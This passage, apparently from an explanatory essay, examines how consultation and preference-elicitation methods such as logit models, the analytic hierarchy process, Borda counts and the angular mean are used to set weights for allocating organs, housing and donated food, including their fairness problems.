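
The review's later proposals on age and quality of life match the groups' concerns, but doctors and researchers had also criticised the treatment of age, so the proposals can't be attributed to patients alone. The designers had not acted on a similar warning from patients in 2015, but by 2025 published research had shown the effect on younger patients, which probably made the new response harder to dismiss.

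### Interviews with policymakers and homeless people

Interviews can reveal what people think about a score without giving them any part in the decision. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who help set housing policy in Los Angeles, two of whom had been homeless. They showed each interviewee a proposed program that would assign homeless people to queues for different kinds of help. In simulations, the program raised the number of people who left homelessness by about 300.

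Ten of the 13 interviewees had mixed feelings about using AI for this purpose before the interview. Afterwards four were more positive, nobody was more negative, and one remained opposed. Most wanted people to keep a role in the decisions. The change of opinion is weak evidence that the program is a good idea, because the interviewers' own research group had developed it. The interviewers also presented its expected benefits without the technical assumptions behind them.

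The policymakers disagreed about fairness. One version of the program gave racial groups equal rates of supportive housing (allocation parity), and another gave them equal rates of leaving homelessness (outcome parity). One policymaker preferred allocation parity because past discrimination could distort predictions of who would do well. Another objected that some people don't need supportive housing, so equal rates might not be the right goal. They were also unsure whether to tell applicants their place in the queue. One said that, if homeless, they would want to know their place, but feared that the information could mislead people in such a complicated system.

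Several had practical objections. For example, the records describe a man with a prosthetic leg and a man with schizophrenia simply as disabled, although they may need very different homes. Some doubted that the records were accurate enough to train any program.

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, Kuo and colleagues (2023) interviewed county staff, service providers and homeless people about a tool that used government records to rank applicants. They used partly finished comic strips to explain each stage of building the tool. People with no knowledge of AI gave specific criticisms of its purpose, its data and how staff used it. But the tool was already in use, so their suggestions could affect only later versions.

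### Objections to consultation

Participants may not represent the people affected. Volunteers need time, confidence and some contact with the authorities, and a homeless person who avoids services is unlikely to hear about an advisory board. Small boards also miss small groups. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the chance that a board of $n$ people picked at random has no member from it is

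$$(1-p)^n.$$

A board of 20 people chosen at random has a 36% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Los Angeles reduced this problem by choosing members deliberately, and its team still recommended separate work with Native Americans, Spanish speakers and survivors of domestic violence. If a board is unrepresentative, it is better to recruit more widely than to leave the choice to officials, who usually represent the applicants even less well.

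Technical difficulty is an obstacle, but often a smaller one than designers assume. Most people can understand that a score counts a jail booking as a sign of need, or that it ignores everything after five years, even if few can check how a program adjusts its weights to narrow a racial gap. Such choices strongly affect which groups gain, but participants depend on experts to tell them that the choices exist. In Los Angeles the statisticians put the choice of outcome to the board but selected the measure of bias themselves, even though different measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

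Delay also harms whoever the old rule disadvantages. If a better kidney rule would have saved some lives each year, those lives were lost throughout a decade of hearings. But consultation doesn't always cause the delay. The Los Angeles board finished most of its work in under two years, and the authority was still using the old questionnaire nine months after the project ended. For lungs, public consultation took six weeks.

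The hardest objection to answer is that officials can use consultation to make a settled decision look democratic. A long list of meetings doesn't show that the people who attended had any influence. OPTN's comment period raises this suspicion because it came late. The Los Angeles process raises it to a lesser degree, because the board had most control over wording and least over who would get a home. Officials can reduce the suspicion by saying at the start which choices are still open, and afterwards which suggestions they rejected and why. The British liver groups asked for something similar when they called on the review to publish its consultation results.

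## Turning people's judgements into weights

Few people can say what percentage of a score should depend on waiting time. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donor kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Most liked the idea of giving each fact about a patient a weight, but could only say which facts mattered more, not how much more. Researchers and public bodies therefore ask easier questions and calculate the weights from the answers.

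### Choosing between two applicants

A common method shows people two invented applicants and asks which one should get the good. A logit model then finds the weights that best explain their choices. If $x_{Ak}$ is applicant A's rating on factor $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the importance of that factor, the model assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k \beta_k (x_{Ak}-x_{Bk})}}.$$

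Suppose the best-fitting values are 0.4 for overcrowding, 0.6 for ill health and 0.2 for waiting time, with each factor rated from 0 to 10. Dividing each value by their total gives weights of 33%, 50% and 17%. If A scores 2 points higher on ill health, B scores 3 points higher on waiting time, and they score the same on overcrowding, A's net advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the model predicts that 65% of people will choose A.

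Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried a version of this for kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should count. The most popular answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94% of comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer won 6%.

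The model gave the most popular patient a score of 1 and the runner-up, a young light drinker with cancer, 0.24. The ratio of the scores gives the odds of choosing one patient over the other, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first. This doesn't mean the first patient's life matters four times as much, because if everyone thought one patient slightly more deserving, everyone would choose that patient and the gap in scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues had not asked anyone to choose between one patient and two, so they used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that produced the same number of transplants.

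In the simulations, the program still matched about 62% of patients, but it matched patients of the most popular type nearly twice as often as those of the least popular. Patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types gained or lost the most. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference. The exact weights can still matter in a points scheme, because changing the weights on several factors can change the order of applicants, as it did with the ten households.

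People's choices can also reflect prejudice. *The Allocation of Scarce Resources* (2004) reports an experiment in which 163 adults ranked 16 people on a housing list for a flat. Applicants' sex made no difference, but participants favoured non-smokers over smokers, mentally healthy people over mentally ill people, and people of average intelligence over highly intelligent ones. Weights fitted to these rankings would deduct points for mental illness, whereas the VI-SPDAT adds them. A council that adopted such weights would directly disadvantage disabled applicants. Someone therefore has to decide which facts may count before asking people to weigh them.

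### The analytic hierarchy process

The US organ network, OPTN, used a different method, the analytic hierarchy process, to help design its lung score. Participants compare factors instead of patients. For each pair, they say which factor matters more and how many times more, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. For example, a participant might say that urgency matters twice as much as survival after a transplant and six times as much as distance, and that survival matters four times as much as distance.

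| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32% |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9% |

If $a_{ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$, and there are $n$ factors, the weight of factor $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\left(\prod_j a_{ij}\right)^{1/n}}{\sum_k\left(\prod_j a_{kj}\right)^{1/n}}.$$

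For urgency, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 6 is 2.29, and dividing by the total of 3.90 gives 59%. The participant's answers are slightly inconsistent, since two of them together imply that urgency matters eight times as much as distance (2 × 4), but the participant's direct comparison was six. The calculation spreads this discrepancy across the weights. If the inconsistencies are large, organisers can ask the participant to reconsider.

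Nearly 200 people completed the lung exercise between August and October 2020. According to minutes published by OPTN, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient group, which included relatives and donors. The score would rank people waiting for a transplant, but only about ten of the 57 people in the patient group (17%) were waiting for one or related to someone who was.

| Share of the total weight | Old policy | OPTN's lung committee | All participants |
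|---|---|---|---|
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Being a child | 4% | 26% | 22% |

The figures for the old policy come from a method that UNOS, the organisation that ran the network, calls revealed preference analysis. It finds the weights that best reproduce the rankings in thousands of past matches. The comparison showed how far the old rules, which sorted patients partly by distance, differed from what people said they wanted.

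The committee and the wider group of participants disagreed about how to weigh urgency against survival. Of the weight given to these two factors, the committee put about 25% on survival, while every group of participants put at least 44% on it. The score adopted in 2023 weighted the two equally, which was closer to the participants' answers. But the exercise covered survival in the first year after a transplant, while the final score counts five years. One person at the committee's meeting suspected that participants had been thinking of the longer term anyway.

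### Sharing out food in Pittsburgh

An early attempt to build a complete allocation rule from individual judgements involved surplus food. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive this food from shops and canteens to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff chose each recipient by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent working with the charity and its partners on a program to recommend recipients.

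They recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one were white. The people who ate the food did not take part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed on eight factors:

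- travel time
- number of clients
- local poverty rate
- local income
- local access to fresh food
- time since the last donation
- number of recent donations
- type of food

A program fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices, using a model similar to the logit model. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose between those and the fitted weights. Ten chose the fitted weights. One of the other five, a shelter director, kept his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the fitted weights predicted 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, not from reactions to individual cases.

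The form of the question also affected what people valued. One member of staff emphasised poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but travel time when she compared organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She eventually chose the weights fitted to her comparisons because she found them more practical.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With $m$ organisations, the one in position $k$ gets $m-k$ points from each ranking. If one model ranks three pantries X, Y, Z and another ranks them Y, Z, X, then X gets 2 points in total, Y gets 3 and Z gets 1, so Y receives the food.

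All but one of the participants who were asked thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. That gave each member of staff about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation 3. Participants defended this on the grounds that staff knew the whole operation, but it left nearly half the votes with the people whose decisions the program was meant to improve.

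Lee and colleagues reran 1,760 donations made over five months in 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality between organisations. It is 0 if all receive the same number of donations and 100 if one receives everything.

| | Staff's actual choices | Participants' program |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
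| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the charity could have spread donations more evenly without asking anyone's opinion. The participants' judgements explain the shift towards poorer areas, which random choice would not have produced. The index also counts a pantry with 20 clients the same as one with 500, so it doesn't measure how much food each person got. A simulation can't show whether volunteers would have agreed to make the new trips.

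All the participants thought including several groups made the program and the charity fairer, and eight came to see the charity more favourably. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. Staff learned that some volunteers cared less about travel time than they had assumed. These responses are encouraging, but the participants had volunteered for the study and had helped build the program, so they were likely to think well of it.

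### Choosing which questions to ask

Surveys of this kind typically have only about ten questions, to avoid tiring people, so the choice of questions matters. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, developed a method for choosing them and applied it to homeless services in Los Angeles. In answering the questions, an agency compares whole housing policies by their results. One version of the method picks questions that minimise worst-case regret, the most an agency could lose by adopting the recommended policy instead of the one that best fits its values.

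For example, suppose an agency rates three policies out of 10 on preventing returns to homelessness and on narrowing racial gaps. P scores 10 and 2, Q scores 8 and 6, and R scores 3 and 9. Nobody knows how much weight the agency puts on each goal. If an analyst had to recommend a policy without asking the agency about its priorities, the safest choice would be Q, which would be at most 3 points worse than the best policy.

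| First question | Worst-case regret after the answer |
|---|---|
| P or Q? | 2.3 points |
| Q or R? | 1.8 points |
| P or R? | 1 point |

The program should therefore ask the agency to choose between P and R. If the agency prefers P, its weight on preventing returns must be at least half, and P can then be at most 1 point worse than the best policy. Earlier methods were mostly designed to learn as much as possible about a person's weights. Vayanos and colleagues instead choose questions whose answers would most improve the final recommendation, and they allow for some inconsistent replies.

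A wrong answer can still lead to a worse recommendation. If the agency's true weight on preventing returns is 30% but its representative picks P by mistake, a program that took the answer as correct would recommend P, which is 2.8 points worse than R. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) likewise warns that the value of choosing questions adaptively depends on the model's assumptions and how much people's answers vary.

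### People who change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers when they judge the same case again. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people judged the same six pairs of kidney patients, among many other pairs, twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. On three pairs, almost everyone agreed and almost nobody changed their mind. On the three controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14% of the time, compared with about 41% for someone who flipped a coin each time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answers throughout.

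Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers, since they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They changed their minds most often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, and a scoring rule has to settle such cases near its cutoff. Random changes should partly cancel out when a public body pools many people's answers, though Boerstler and colleagues did not test this. Changes would not cancel out if a news story shifted everyone's answers in the same direction.

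They also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people, fitted to all their sessions, agreed on 78%. Part of each person's apparent inconsistency comes from estimating a model from about 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

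### Reasons that a simple formula misses

People can also reason in ways that adding up points does not capture. Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or otherwise gave unequal weight to equal increases in a factor. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many.

Suppose someone values a patient at 1 point per year of life gained, plus 6 points for having any children. A patient with one child who would gain 12 years is worth 18 points, and one with three children who would gain 10 years is worth 16. A formula that instead gives 3 points per child scores them 15 and 19, which reverses the order. This kind of error systematically favours large families. Other interviewees thought that dependants mattered only if they were young, so the weight they gave to having dependants varied with the dependants' ages.

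Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions while explaining them, including two who reconsidered whether dependants should count at all. A one-time survey that didn't collect reasons would record only their first view. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is in the population, but it shows that a model can predict many of a person's choices while misrepresenting their reasons.

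More flexible models can help. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from the decision rules that people described in these interviews, and reports high accuracy on choices about kidney allocation. Sometimes a simple points scheme is enough for a public body. It can represent the threshold in the example by giving 6 points for having any children and no extra points for having more than one.

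### When a majority sets the weights

Even if everyone's weights are accurate, combining them can leave a minority worse off. Suppose a council asks 80 long-standing residents and 20 recent arrivals how to divide a score between waiting time and overcrowding. The long-standing residents want 80% of the score to depend on waiting time, while the recent arrivals want 20%. Averaging all 100 answers gives waiting time a weight of 68%.

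The typical resident in the ten-household example is rated 8 for waiting time and 4 for overcrowding, while the typical arrival is rated 3 and 8.

| Weight on waiting time | Typical resident | Typical arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the arrivals' choice | 4.8 | **7.0** |
| 68%, the average | **6.7** | 4.6 |
| 80%, the residents' choice | **7.2** | 4.0 |

The arrivals' answers lowered the weight on waiting time by 12 points, but their typical household still ranks below the typical resident household. Averaging serves a minority even worse when groups want opposite things. If 60% of voters want to add a point for each year in the district and 40% want to subtract one, the average adds 0.2 points a year. If no other factor counts, households are then ranked exactly as the majority wanted.

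Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose that a group with a share $\alpha$ of the voters should agree with the final ranking on at least a share $\alpha$ of all pairs of applicants. They treat each group's weights as an arrow $\theta_i$ pointing in some direction, and choose the arrow $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\angle(\theta,\theta_i)^2,$$

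where $\angle$ is the angle between two arrows. They prove that this "angular mean" is never more than $(1-\alpha_i)\times180°$ from any group's arrow. If applicants' characteristics are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights agree on a share $1-\angle/180°$ of pairs, so every group gets at least its due on average.

In the housing example, the angular mean puts 67% on waiting time, almost the same as the ordinary average. By the formula, the arrivals agree with the ranking on about 72% of pairs, far more than the 20% they are due, but their typical household still comes second. The standard protects a group's opinions about who should rank higher, not its members' chances of a flat. When 60% of voters want to reward years in the district and 40% want to penalise them, the angular mean can meet the standard only by giving most of the weight to a factor neither group asked for.

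Baharav and colleagues tested several methods on three sets of real preferences, including those from the Pittsburgh food project and 404 people's judgements about kidneys. People's weights were similar enough that the choice of method hardly mattered. The methods differed more when they kept only the two factors that divided people most. In the kidney data, ordinary averaging gave the worst-served voter 0.3 times the agreement they were due, while the angular mean gave them 3.3 times. But one voter in 404 is due agreement on only 0.25% of pairs, so a method can pass this test even when a voter disagrees with its ranking on more than 99% of pairs.

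### Protecting people from bad weights

A public body can set limits on the weights before anyone votes. If the council capped the weight for waiting time at 40%, the typical arrival would score 6.0 and the typical resident 5.6. Such a limit can protect a small group whatever the majority wants, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sets it. The council would need a reason for the cap that does not depend on the vote, such as a legal duty to help overcrowded households.

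Publishing each group's answers separately would show the split between 80% and 20% that the average of 68% hides. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) shows that OPTN did this for lungs and again for kidneys. In the lung results, staff who recover organs gave more weight to placement efficiency than other groups did. Separate figures are much less reliable for very small groups, such as the ten or so participants connected with someone on the lung waiting list.

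Discussion before a vote lets people change their minds for good reasons. The lung committee met on October 21, 2020 to understand its members' different views before repeating the exercise two days later (OPTN, 2020). Staff had warned members that they might have to explain the strengths of a view they opposed. Such discussion should help with the kind of second thoughts people had in the kidney interviews, though a confident doctor may also persuade a patient who was right the first time.

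People can also see simulated results before they choose. OPTN gave its committee a tool that let members change the weights and watch patients move up or down in three sample matches. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), people compare entire policies by six predicted results. These include separate transplant rates for socially disadvantaged patients and for patients whose antibodies make them hard to match, so participants can see how a policy would affect each group. This approach depends on accurate predictions, and OPTN's simulation of the lung score wrongly predicted that patients with blood type O would gain.

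All these methods limit people to the options the designers offer. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice, and calls for forms of participation that let people express more. For instance, a parent asked to weigh distance against a sibling's place can't answer by asking for a better school nearby.
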